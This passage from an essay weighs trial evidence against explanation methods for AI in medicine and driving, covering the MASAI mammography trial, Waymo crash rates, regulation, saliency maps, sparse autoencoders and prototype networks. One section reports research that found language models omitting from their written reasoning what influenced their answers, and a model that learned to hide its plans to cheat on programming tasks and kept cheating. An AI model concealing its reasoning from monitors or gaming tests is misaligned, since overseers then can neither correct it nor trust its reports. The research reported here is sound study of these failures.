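| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers decided in advance to count AI-supported screening as non-inferior if they could rule out a rise of more than 20% in interval cancers. The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The trial therefore met its target, but the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the 12% difference as a reduction due to AI, which the trial did not establish.

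The increase in detection is better supported, but its value to patients is less certain. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group than in the other (338 against 262), but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the additional cancers may have been slow-growing ones that would have been found at a later screening or never caused harm. Later screening rounds should help settle this.

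At least one radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI, so the trial does not show that the network would be safe alone. The radiologists also saw the marks, a simple kind of explanation that shows where to look but not why. The trial cannot separate the effect of the marks from that of the risk scores. It does show that a screening programme can safely use a network whose features no one understands, at least under the trial's conditions.

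Those conditions were quite narrow. The trial took place in one country with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and moderately to highly experienced radiologists, and the researchers did not record race or ethnicity. Evidence from elsewhere is encouraging but less rigorous. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* cites a German study of 463,094 women in routine screening. Radiologists using AI detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 for radiologists not using it, and the share of women called back for more tests did not rise.

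### Waymo's crash record

The evidence on driverless cars comes from crash rates instead of randomised trials. Waymo, a US company owned by Alphabet, runs taxis without human drivers in several cities. The latest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. Waymo's researchers took the human crash rates from police and mileage data and matched them to the places, road types and vehicle types of Waymo's service.

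Waymo's rate was significantly lower for crashes with any reported injury, crashes in which an airbag deployed and crashes with suspected serious injuries. The largest total reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where injury crashes were 96% less frequent (confidence interval 87% to 99%). Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly less frequent, and none of the 11 crash types was significantly more frequent.

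The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by insurers, has since independently compared Waymo's cars with human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people usually report to the police, over about 50 million driverless miles. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher. The underlying paper, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), is a preprint that has not completed peer review.

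Both comparisons depend on how researchers calculate the human crash rate. People fail to report about half of all crashes, while driverless car companies have had to report even minor scrapes. The IIHS researchers therefore judged from each description whether a typical driver would have called the police, and kept only 22% of 736 crashes from all companies. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues found in *Do time of day and day of week matter* that human drivers crash more often late at night, when Waymo does a larger share of its driving. Matching the human rate to Waymo's hours and locations raised it by a factor of 1.41 to 1.71.

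How the cars were used also limits the result. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the IIHS study period, although 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen there. The cars often travel empty, so there are fewer people to injure. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) adds that crash counts leave out other dangers, such as passing school buses and blocking emergency vehicles.

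These limits don't account for a difference this large, and there is good evidence that Waymo's service causes fewer injuries than human drivers on the streets where it operates. But the comparisons measure the whole service, including its sensors, hand-written rules and choice of roads, so they cannot show whether the networks have learned valid features.

### How much a clean record proves

Crashes with injuries are frequent enough to count. Rarer failures need much larger samples, and a formula called the rule of three shows how large. Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of cases, and the cases are independent. The probability of seeing no failure in n cases is

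(1 − p)ⁿ

The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

A network that makes no dangerous error in 300 cases could still have a dangerous error rate of 1%. Lowering that upper bound to 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 cases without such an error.

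*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US rate of fatal crashes at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive roughly 210 to 270 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its rate is lower. A single fatal crash would raise the upper bound on the fleet's rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of miles driven, and the distance needed to roughly 340 to 430 million miles. The peer-reviewed study covered 56.7 million miles. Even with no fatal crashes, that distance would only have ruled out rates above 5.3 per 100 million miles, about four times the human rate.

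Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, which is approaching the distance such a test needs. Its own figures, which are not peer-reviewed in this form, show about 3 crashes with serious or fatal injuries, compared with about 58 expected from human drivers. But these miles were driven in several cities and over years of software updates. They are good evidence about the current version only if the updates have not introduced new failures.

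Large medical trials have the same problem with small groups of patients. Suppose a type of tumour occurs in 1 in 2,000 women screened. The AI group in MASAI, with 53,043 women, would include about 27 women with it. Even if screening detected all 27 tumours, the true miss rate could be as high as about 11%.

The rule also assumes that the tested cases resemble future ones and that failures are independent. A new scanner or a faulty update can break both assumptions by causing many failures at once. For some military operations, nobody can run a representative trial.

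### What regulators require

Regulators can require developers to test a system, to inform its users or to explain its outputs. In medicine they rely mostly on testing and informing users. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats software that analyses medical images as a medical device, and its developer must provide evidence that it is safe and effective for a stated use. Most developers of AI devices do this by showing that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. They can often show this with tests on stored images, which are much less demanding than the testing London asks for.

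FDA guidance recommends that developers tell users what a device is for, how well it performed, what data they tested it on and what its known limitations are. The agency has no general requirement that a network be interpretable. Developers can ask the FDA to authorise planned software changes and the tests each change must pass in advance, so that they don't need a new application for every update.

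One US rule comes close to requiring explanations. Some software that advises doctors is exempt from regulation as a medical device if doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations. But the exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, such as networks that analyse mammograms or images of skin.

The EU AI Act sets separate requirements for the accuracy and transparency of AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. Article 13 requires developers to make a system transparent enough that the organisations using it can interpret its output and use it appropriately. Developers must also supply instructions that state the system's purpose, tested accuracy and known risks and, where applicable, describe the information it provides to help explain its output.

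Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system. They must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override or stop it, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Neither article requires an inherently interpretable network. What counts as interpreting an output is less clear. A radiologist might need to know only what a risk score of 8 means for the probability of cancer, or might also need to know why this mammogram received an 8.

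Article 86 requires explanation more directly. It gives people a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them. This right covers only listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and diagnosis from medical images is not one of them.

In 2026 the EU deferred the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The new dates are December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk and August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Those products included medical devices when the Act passed in 2024. The Act does not apply to AI used only for military purposes.

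### Monitoring after deployment

Defenders of testing respond to the problems of rare failures and changing software by proposing to keep testing after deployment. London asks for a plan to audit each system and reassess its accuracy as conditions change. Kristina Lång, who led the MASAI trial, also calls for continuous monitoring, ecancer reports. A widely used system handles far more cases than any trial could include.

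Monitoring takes longer to work when failures take longer to become visible. A missed cancer may take years to appear. The last women joined MASAI in December 2022, and follow-up of all participants was complete only by December 2025. A hospital that waited for interval cancers to reveal a fault might have replaced the software by then.

Crashes are visible at once, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found that the US data are still too poor to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars continuously. Companies have to report crashes but not the miles they drive, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate crash rates for its competitors. The IIHS researchers also had to review the crash descriptions by hand, which they consider unsustainable as fleets grow, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

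Monitoring also finds failures only after they have happened. Over 30,000 cases, a fault that affects 1 case in 10,000 has a 95% chance of occurring at least once, and it will occur three times on average. In a high-stakes domain, each occurrence could cause a death. The developers then have to find the cause before they can fix it, and they can't tell from a record of outcomes which feature was responsible.

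## The view that a trained network can be explained afterwards

Developers can try to find the feature behind a failure with a post hoc explanation. This doesn't change the network's parameters, so developers can keep their most capable network at full accuracy. It also works on networks that hospitals already use, and training can still form features that nobody has named.

Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, argue for this view in medicine. They say that models which are transparent by design often lack the capacity needed for medical images. Doctors therefore need explanations of the more capable networks, so that they can compare an output with medical knowledge and notice when it rests on an artefact. Mumuni and Mumuni note that such an explanation may not be faithful to the network, so the argument depends on whether anyone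 can check that it is.

### DARPA's explainable AI programme

In May 2017, DARPA, the research agency of the US military, launched a programme with a similar aim, to develop models that were easier to explain and still performed well. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe "an inherent tension" between how well a model performs and how well people can explain it. They illustrate it with a graph that puts deep learning at the accurate but opaque end, though they call it notional, meaning that nobody had measured the positions.

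It funded three strategies. Some teams changed deep networks to learn more explainable features, and others built models that were interpretable from the start. The third strategy, model induction, was purely post hoc. Teams experimented on a finished model to infer an approximate, explainable one. The intended users were intelligence analysts, who must decide which of a system's recommendations to pursue, and operators who send autonomous vehicles on missions.

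Gunning and Aha thought that only experiments with people could measure how well an explanation works. The planned measures included users' satisfaction, performance, trust and mental model of the system. None of these directly tests whether an explanation is faithful to the system, but someone who can predict what a system will do probably has a fairly accurate account of it.

The programme ended in 2021, according to XAITK, a collection of its software. Programme manager Matt Turek reported in *Explainable AI (XAI)* that about 12,700 people had taken part in its studies by then. Users preferred systems that gave explanations. The explanations improved their performance only if the task was hard enough for help to matter, and were more useful when the AI was wrong. The effort of interpreting an explanation could also make people perform worse. Turek's slides list these conclusions without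 effect sizes.

Guided zoom compares the evidence behind a classification with the evidence the network used in training. It raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on birds, from 86.9% to 88.3% on dogs and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. In another project, radiologists saw training examples chosen to explain how a network detected a collapsed lung. They could then predict the network's answer more accurately than they could predict the condition itself.

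*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, And Bad Mental Models*, one team's less encouraging account of the programme, reports that many agents trained by trial and error seemed to perform well but were extremely brittle and did not lend themselves to explanation. Starting with the best-performing model therefore does not guarantee that it has a sensible strategy to explain.

### Dividing an output among the inputs

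The most common post hoc methods give each part of the input a score, called an attribution. For images, the scores form a heat map, also called a saliency map. The simplest score is the gradient, the output's sensitivity to each input value. But a gradient can be zero for an input that mattered. Suppose a network computes a risk score from two inputs:

f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁ + 2x₂, 2)

For the input (1, 1) the sum is 3, so the score is at its maximum of 2. A slight change to either input leaves the score at 2, so both gradients are 0. Yet the score would be 0 if both inputs were 0.

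Integrated gradients avoids this problem by averaging the gradient along a path. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, give the formula, which for input i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xᵢ dα

Here x̄ is a baseline that represents the absence of the feature, typically zero. As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to its actual value. In the example, the sum is 3α and reaches the maximum at α = 2/3. Up to that point the gradients are 1 and 2, and afterwards they are 0, so their averages are 2/3 and 4/3. Each input changes by 1, so these are also the attributions. They add up to 2, the difference between the score and the baseline's score.

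The attributions depend on the baseline. If the baseline is (1, 0), which has a score of 1, the first input gets an attribution of 0 and the second gets 1. With an all-black baseline, a black pixel in a skin image always gets 0, although black is one of the six colours that the ABCD rule counts.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, average what each input adds to the score over every order of adding the inputs. If x₁ comes first, it raises the score from 0 to 1. If it comes second, it adds nothing, because x₂ alone already gives 2, so its Shapley value is 1/2. x₂ adds 2 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so its value is 3/2. These attributions also add up to 2, but they divide it differently from integrated gradients. Both methods are correct, but they measure slightly different things, and a doctor who sees only the heat map won't know which one it shows.

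Exact Shapley values require the network's output for every combination of inputs. An image divided into 20 regions has about a million combinations, so a popular method called SHAP approximates the values. LIME, another popular method, runs the network on many altered copies of one image and fits a simple weighted sum to the outputs. DARPA called this kind of method model induction.

Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer, where each filter k produces a coarse grid of numbers Aᵏ. For the score S of a chosen class, it computes

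αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

where Z is the number of squares in the grid and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Imagine a grid of two squares and two filters, which produce (4, 0) and (0, 2). The network averages each filter's numbers, which gives 2 and 1, and subtracts the second average from the first to get a score of 1. The αs are then 1/2 and −1/2, and the weighted sum is (2, −1). Grad-CAM replaces the −1 with zero and highlights only the left square.

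Before that replacement, the two squares add up to exactly the score. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) points out that in networks that average their filters this way, the map is just the score rearranged. The map is therefore faithful to the network's last step, but it can't serve as independent evidence that the score is right.

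### Randomising the network

A heat map can explain what a network has learned only if the map would look different for a network that had learned nothing. Adebayo and colleagues built two sanity checks on this idea. In one, they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and compared the maps before and after. In the other, they trained a new copy of the network on shuffled labels. The copy memorised over 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images, so its maps should have differed from those of a network trained on the true labels.

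Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero on their way back through the network, failed because its maps barely changed even when all the weights were random. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The signs of its attributions became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the last layers were randomized, but the outline of a bird was still visible after many more layers were randomized. Integrated gradients multiplies the gradient by the input, so even a random gradient gives a picture shaped like the input. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network, and found them strikingly similar.

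Later researchers have questioned what failing the check means. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, noted that a picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a random network's map and a correct map of a trained network might both show it. They built a task without this problem by joining photographs in pairs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and training a network to name only the object from one group. Guided backpropagation highlighted both objects for the random network but only the espresso for the trained one, so it passed. Yona and Greenfeld suspect that the check, done carefully, may be too easy to pass to separate good methods from bad ones.

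Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the check also rewards noise. It gives a better score when two maps are less similar, and two maps of random noise have almost nothing in common. A faithful map should stay partly the same, because if the early layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can, whether its weights are trained or random. The lake should therefore stay blank in both maps. When Binder and colleagues blurred parts of images to see which ones affected the output, guided backpropagation predicted the effects much better than plain gradients or integrated gradients did.

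The failure of guided backpropagation is therefore weaker evidence against it than it first seemed. Binder and colleagues still accept that an explanation should depend on what the network has learned, and recent methods do not always meet this standard. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) describes a method called SplitLRP and checks it by randomising the last three layers of an image network. Two of three similarity measures stayed at about 0.99 or higher, where 1 means no change. However, *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) reports that methods which remove parts of the input, including Shapley values, reliably pass the check. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the methods it tested that leave the gradients unmodified are also sensitive to randomisation.

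However, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the checks necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass them and still be uninformative for the task at hand.

### Removing what the map highlights

A more direct test is to remove the highlighted parts of an image in order of importance and record how quickly the network's confidence falls. In this deletion test, the area under the confidence curve should be small if the map is faithful.

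The result depends on how the researchers remove a region. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) compared saliency methods on a network that classifies breast MRI scans. When they covered regions with black, the best method had an area of 0.346, hardly better than the 0.355 for removing regions in random order. When they instead excluded the regions from the network's attention calculations, the two best methods scored 0.336 and the random order scored 0.512. The network and the maps were the same both times. A black patch is unlike anything the network saw in training, so the network's confidence may fall because the image looks strange rather than because evidence is missing.

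Poolpol and colleagues consider attention masking the more reliable test, so this is good evidence that the better maps highlight regions that affect the output. But their network classified only 57% of the test scans correctly, and they don't know whether the methods would rank the same way on more accurate networks.

Knowing which regions matter could still do little to help a doctor tell whether an output is wrong. Chapagai and colleagues tested this by training two networks on chest X-rays from a US research hospital and running them on images from that hospital, from Stanford and from two hospitals in Hanoi. The Grad-CAM maps passed the randomisation check. On the Stanford images that radiologists had also marked, the map's highest point fell inside the abnormality at most 57.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for the radiologists.

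Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks reported were false alarms, depending on the network and hospital. Chapagai and colleagues tried to detect these false alarms by measuring how strongly each map concentrated on the chest. Adding this measure to a detector based mainly on the network's own confidence never raised the AUC for detecting errors by more than 0.011. For one network, once confidence was taken into account, maps that concentrated on the chest went with slightly more errors at the training hospital but fewer in Hanoi, so a detector tuned at the training hospital did worse in Hanoi.

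The measure is crude, because a false alarm for pneumonia can come from the lungs. A radiologist who studies a map closely might notice more. But hospitals should not use this kind of measure as an automatic warning. The result fits Ghassemi and colleagues' view that current explanations can't be relied on for individual patients.

### Concepts and features inside the network

A heat map that highlights a lesion's border doesn't show whether the network responded to the border's irregularity, colour or sharpness. In 2018, Been Kim and colleagues introduced a method that starts from a concept, a property that people can name. To find out whether a skin-lesion network uses "irregular border", a researcher collects a set of images with irregular borders and a set of random images, runs both through the network and records the representations at one layer. The researcher then trains a linear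 classifier to tell the sets apart by their representations. The concept activation vector is the direction in which the classifier's score for the concept rises fastest.

The researcher then measures how the network's output changes when the representation moves slightly in that direction. Suppose the representation has two numbers, the gradient of the malignancy score is (2, −1) and the concept vector is (0.6, 0.8). The score changes at a rate of 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4, so adding a little of the concept raises the malignancy score. The researcher repeats this for many images of malignant lesions and reports the share with a positive rate. A meaningless direction can produce a high share by chance, so Kim and colleagues compare each concept with vectors made from random sets of images.

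They tried the method on a network that graded diabetic eye disease and often mistook mild cases for moderate ones. For mild disease, the network responded to the expected signs but also to a sign more typical of moderate disease. A doctor could recognize this as a possible cause of the errors.

The method can find only concepts that someone thinks of testing. The vector may also represent more than the concept it is named after. If the example images with irregular borders are darker than the random ones, the vector will partly represent darkness.

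Sparse autoencoders don't need a list of concepts. They rest on the idea that a network can represent more features than its representation has numbers, by giving each feature its own direction and using only a few at once. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained on the representations h of the finished one. It turns h into a longer list of feature values z, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild h from them:

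z = ReLU(Eh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

The matrices E and D and the constants b and c are what it learns. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, usually with a fixed length of 1. The loss is

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the representation, the second penalises active features, and λ sets the balance between them. Suppose h is (3, 4) and the autoencoder has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It could rebuild h from the first two directions, with values 3 and 4 and a penalty of 7λ, or from the third alone, with a value of 5 and a penalty of only 5λ. Training therefore favours the single feature. People, or a language model, then name each feature from the inputs that activate it most strongly.

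In 2024, Ahmed Abdulaal and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on a pretrained image network's representations of chest X-rays. A language model then described the features using the radiology reports of images that activated them, and the descriptions could be used in writing new reports. This gives doctors words instead of coloured regions. However, a fitting description is only evidence about which images activate a feature, and doesn't yet show how the feature affects an output.

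The randomisation check also raises doubts about sparse autoencoders. In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues trained them on language models whose weights had been randomised, and the features scored about as well on automatic measures of interpretability as those from trained models. Features that are easy to name may therefore reflect patterns in the data more than anything the network learned. In the same year, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind reported that a simple linear classifier detected harmful requests better than sparse autoencoder features did. Linear classifiers, the older method, may be the better tool for someone who already knows which concept they are looking for.

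### A language model's written reasoning

Language models can also write out their reasoning before they answer. The steps look like an explanation anyone can read, with no heat map or vector to interpret. The model produces them itself and its answer can depend on them, so they are not strictly a post hoc explanation. Its earlier words are part of the input for the next ones, so it may need the steps to do a long calculation. But the model computes each word in its representations, and nothing guarantees that the text describes that computation.

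Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a language model's explanation of its answer can omit what influenced it. They gave models example questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, and wrote plausible arguments for it that did not mention the pattern. Models trained to reason at length have the same problem. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%.

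A model's written reasoning can still reveal a great deal, and developers monitor it for signs of misbehaviour, but training can make it less useful. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that a model penalised for writing about its plans to cheat on programming tasks learned to leave the plans out and often kept cheating. If a hospital trained a model to write reasoning that doctors approve of, the text could become more convincing without any change in how the model reaches its diagnoses.

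### Explanations that training did not ask for

The main objection to all these methods is that ordinary training rewards only correct outputs. It doesn't push a skin network to represent border irregularity as one direction, separate from darkness, or to make its computation fit a sum of attributions. That form comes from the explanation method. A linear classifier will return some direction for any set of examples, and a sparse autoencoder will return a list of features for any set of representations, including those of a random network. Cynthia Rudin adds that an explanation can't match the original model completely, because it would then be the original model, so it must be wrong for some patients, and the doctor doesn't know which ones.

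Defenders can reply that an explanation is a hypothesis that experiments on the network can test. If a feature supposedly represents irregular borders and raises the malignancy score, a researcher can set it to zero and see whether the score falls, or increase it while the network processes an image of a smooth lesion and see whether the score rises. In 2024, Anthropic researchers fixed a language model's feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at a high value, and the model brought the bridge into unrelated conversations and even claimed to be the bridge. The feature affected the output in the way its name suggested. Such an experiment can't be done on a doctor's brain, and its result doesn't depend on whether people find the explanation convincing.

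This is a good answer to the claim that post hoc explanations are mere stories, but each experiment supports only a limited conclusion. Raising a feature far above its normal values can produce effects that the feature never has in ordinary use, much as a black patch can disrupt a network that was not trained on images containing one. An important feature may also look irrelevant because setting it to zero changes little when another feature carries the same information. Finally, the results have been shown only for the images the researchers tried, so a hospital that relies on them for a new patient is still relying on a track record, that of the explanation rather than the network.

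## The view that the network itself should be interpretable

Rudin thinks that people who make high-stakes decisions should not have to depend on the track record of an explanation. Her argument has four steps.

1. An explanation that matched a black box for every input could replace it, and nobody would need the black box. If people still need the black box, its explanation must be wrong for some inputs.
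2. The person making the decision cannot tell whether the present case is one of those inputs.
3. That person therefore cannot trust the explanation, or the black box that it is supposed to justify.
4. An inherently interpretable model provides its own explanation, which is faithful to what the model computes. Developers should therefore build such models for high-stakes decisions.

### Does a separate explanation have to be wrong?

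Rudin usually uses "explanation" to mean a second model built to reproduce most of the black box's outputs. For such models, her claim is true almost by definition.

But many explanations are not meant to describe everything a network computes. For example, a researcher might find that smoothing a lesion's border lowers its malignancy score. That finding can be exactly true even though it leaves out most of the network's computation.

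An explanation of a network's output for one patient can be exact. For example, the function min(x₁ + 2x₂, 2) equals x₁ + 2x₂ wherever that sum is below 2. Similarly, in networks that replace negative numbers with zero between their layers, the score for a class is exactly a weighted sum of the input values close to almost any input. In Esteva and colleagues' skin network, however, that sum would have about 268,000 terms, and the weights would differ from one image to the next. Making it short enough for a doctor to read would mean dropping or merging terms, so it would no longer be exact. Rudin's claim therefore holds in the weaker form that an explanation of a large image network can be exact or readable, but probably not both.

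An omission in an explanation can matter as much as an error. Rudin shows a photograph of a husky with two heat maps, one marking the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute". The maps look essentially the same. Both may correctly mark the pixels that mattered, but neither helps explain why the network would choose one answer over the other. She adds that researchers often publish only the map for the correct answer, which hides the problem.

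### Can users tell when it is wrong?

Rudin imagines an explanation model that agrees with the black box 90% of the time, and concludes that nobody can trust it because a tenth of the explanations are wrong. A hospital can easily catch some of these errors by running both models on the patient and ignoring the explanation if their outputs differ. Errors are harder to catch when the outputs agree for different reasons, as with the rule based on race that reproduced a model based on age and criminal history. A researcher could look for such cases by experimenting on the network, but a doctor with a patient waiting doesn't have the time or the tools.

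An explanation that is wrong 10% of the time could still be useful. Doctors use tests that are wrong more often, and they can allow for the errors because someone has compared the tests with biopsies or later diagnoses. Explanations have no comparable check, and researchers still disagree about how to measure faithfulness, so the stronger version of Rudin's point is that users don't know how often an explanation is wrong.

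Rudin also gives practical reasons that don't depend on faithfulness. COMPAS, a proprietary model that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, does not account for the seriousness of the current crime. Judges have to allow for it themselves, and she suspects that many don't know this. With a transparent model, they could see that this factor was missing. Similarly, a doctor who wants to adjust a risk score for a patient's family history has to know whether the score already includes it.

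COMPAS also needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If people mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) will have at least one error. This is a good argument for models with few inputs, but it hardly applies to networks that read images directly. Her point about repairs applies more widely. When a black box with an explanation goes wrong, developers have two models to troubleshoot.

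### What the conclusion still needs

Even if users cannot trust post hoc explanations, it doesn't follow that a network has to be interpretable. London would say that a hospital can rely on trials instead of explanations. Rudin would have to answer that trials miss too much, such as rare cases and information that the model never received.

Her conclusion also requires an interpretable model that is accurate enough. Rudin and Carlson (2019) say in *The Secrets of Machine Learning* that people can "pretty much always" find one. The model's built-in explanation also has to be both faithful and understandable. A model with three rules about age and earlier arrests clearly meets that requirement, but it is much less clear what would meet it for a network that classifies photographs.

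Rudin doesn't think one definition of interpretability can cover every field. She calls a model interpretable if developers have restricted its form so that it is useful to someone or fits what people know about the subject. A restriction can be light, such as a rule that the predicted risk can't fall as a certain input rises. For complex data, she suggests models that compare a new case with earlier ones.

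Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, sort the existing designs into five families.

- Attribution-based networks compute how much each feature contributes to the output, as a step in reaching that output.
- Function-based networks contain components with an explicit form that people can read, such as a curve they can plot.
- Concept-based networks learn properties that people can name, such as "irregular border", and use them to make the prediction.
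- Prototype-based networks compare the input with representative cases from training.
- Rule-based networks include logical rules, for example "if the border is irregular and there are more than three colours, recommend a biopsy".

An explanation layer alone does not make a network interpretable. Ji and colleagues warn that, without further constraints, the contributions in an attribution-based network can be unstable or reflect misleading correlations. Suppose the output is x₁ × x₂. The network could use x₂ as the weight on the input x₁, or x₁ as the weight on the input x₂. The output is the same, but the first version attributes all of it to x₁ and the second attributes all of it to x₂. One design, SENN, trains the weights to stay close to the gradients. Here the gradients are x₂ for the first input and x₁ for the second, so neither version matches both, and training favours functions whose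 weights have a more stable meaning.

Prototype-based networks are the best test of Rudin's position for image data, because she helped develop them and researchers have tried them on medical scans.

### How a prototype network works

A prototype is a training example, or part of one, that a network stores and compares with new inputs. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, including Rudin, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, a prototype network trained to identify 200 species of birds. The paper compares the network's method to that of a birdwatcher who recognizes a sparrow because its head and wing bars look like those of a typical sparrow.

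The network starts with an ordinary pretrained backbone, which turns a photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 squares. Each square holds a list of several hundred numbers, the representation of one patch of the photograph. A prototype p is a list of the same length. ProtoPNet has ten prototypes per species, or 2,000 in total, and computes the squared distance between each prototype and each patch z:

d = Σᵢ (zᵢ − pᵢ)²

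It then converts the distance into a similarity score:

s = log((d + 1)/(d + ε))

The small constant ε keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. If ε is 0.0001, a distance of 0 scores 9.21, a distance of 0.1 scores about 2.40 and a distance of 4 scores about 0.22, so only close matches get high scores. For each prototype the network keeps the highest of the 49 scores, so it doesn't matter where in the photograph the bird's head is.

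The last layer multiplies these scores by weights and adds them up for each species. In a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, one patch scored 6.50 against a prototype of that species' head and another scored 4.39 against a prototype of its wing. Both scores counted toward the total for the red-bellied woodpecker, which was the highest of any species.

The same calculation would work for a skin lesion. Imagine a network with one malignant prototype, which shows an irregular border, and one benign prototype, which shows a smooth border. The closest patches are at distances of 0.1 from the malignant prototype and 4 from the benign one. If each prototype counts only towards its own class, with a weight of 1, the totals are 2.40 for malignant and 0.22 for benign, which convert to a 90% probability of malignancy. A doctor can look at both prototypes, see which patches matched them and check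 the sum.

Training has three stages. In the first, the last layer's weights stay fixed while the backbone and the prototypes change. The loss is

L = E + λ₁ × mean(d_own) − λ₂ × mean(d_other)

E penalises wrong classifications. For each training image, d_own is the smallest distance from any of its patches to a prototype of its own species, and d_other is the smallest distance from any of its patches to a prototype of another species. Training therefore pulls at least one patch of each image towards a prototype of the right species and pushes all its patches away from the prototypes of other species.

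After the first stage, a prototype is still only a list of numbers and may not correspond to any picture. The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the representation of the nearest patch from a training image of the same species. People can then look at that patch and see what the network compares new images with.

Projection moves the prototypes, so it could change the network's answers. Chen and colleagues prove that a correct answer stays the same if the prototypes move slightly and the leading species is far enough ahead. With ten prototypes per species, their formula requires a lead of at least about 14 points, so the guarantee covers only clear cases.

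The third stage pushes the last layer's weights between each species and the prototypes of other species towards zero, so that the network relies less on reasoning such as "this is not a sparrow, so it is probably a woodpecker". Depending on the backbone, the finished network was between 3.5 percentage points less accurate and 2.9 points more accurate than the same backbone with an ordinary last layer.

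A review of such networks, *This looks like what?* (2025), gives three reasons why people consider ProtoPNet inherently interpretable: the last layer is a simple weighted sum, the decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes show meaningful and representative parts of the data. The design guarantees only the first two, so someone has to check that the prototypes are meaningful in each new network.

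### Prototypes for breast cancer

In *IAIA-BL*, Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) applied ProtoPNet to mammograms. They found that the network's accuracy was high but that it relied on parts of the image that had no medical connection with the answer, so they changed the design.

The researchers who built the IAIA-BL network argue that a probability of cancer is of little use to a radiologist by itself. US guidelines recommend a biopsy for any lesion with more than a 2% chance of malignancy, so the recommendation is the same at 5% and at 95%. IAIA-BL therefore starts with the margin of a breast mass, which radiologists also assess themselves. A margin can be circumscribed (sharply defined), indistinct or spiculated (with radiating spikes), and spiculated margins are a typical sign of cancer.

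The data were 1,136 images of masses from 484 patients in Duke University's health system. Barnett and colleagues excluded two other types of margin, which left 516 images, and kept 78 of these for testing. A radiologist marked the relevant part of the margin in 30 images, and the loss penalised the network for finding matches outside the marks. IAIA-BL also averages the nine highest patch scores for each prototype, because a single patch rarely shows a whole margin. The final network has only 11 prototypes, so a radiologist can examine them all.

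The network adds up the similarity scores to get a score for each type of margin: c for circumscribed, i for indistinct and s for spiculated. It then computes the probability of malignancy from these three numbers alone:

y = −16c − 10i + 6s

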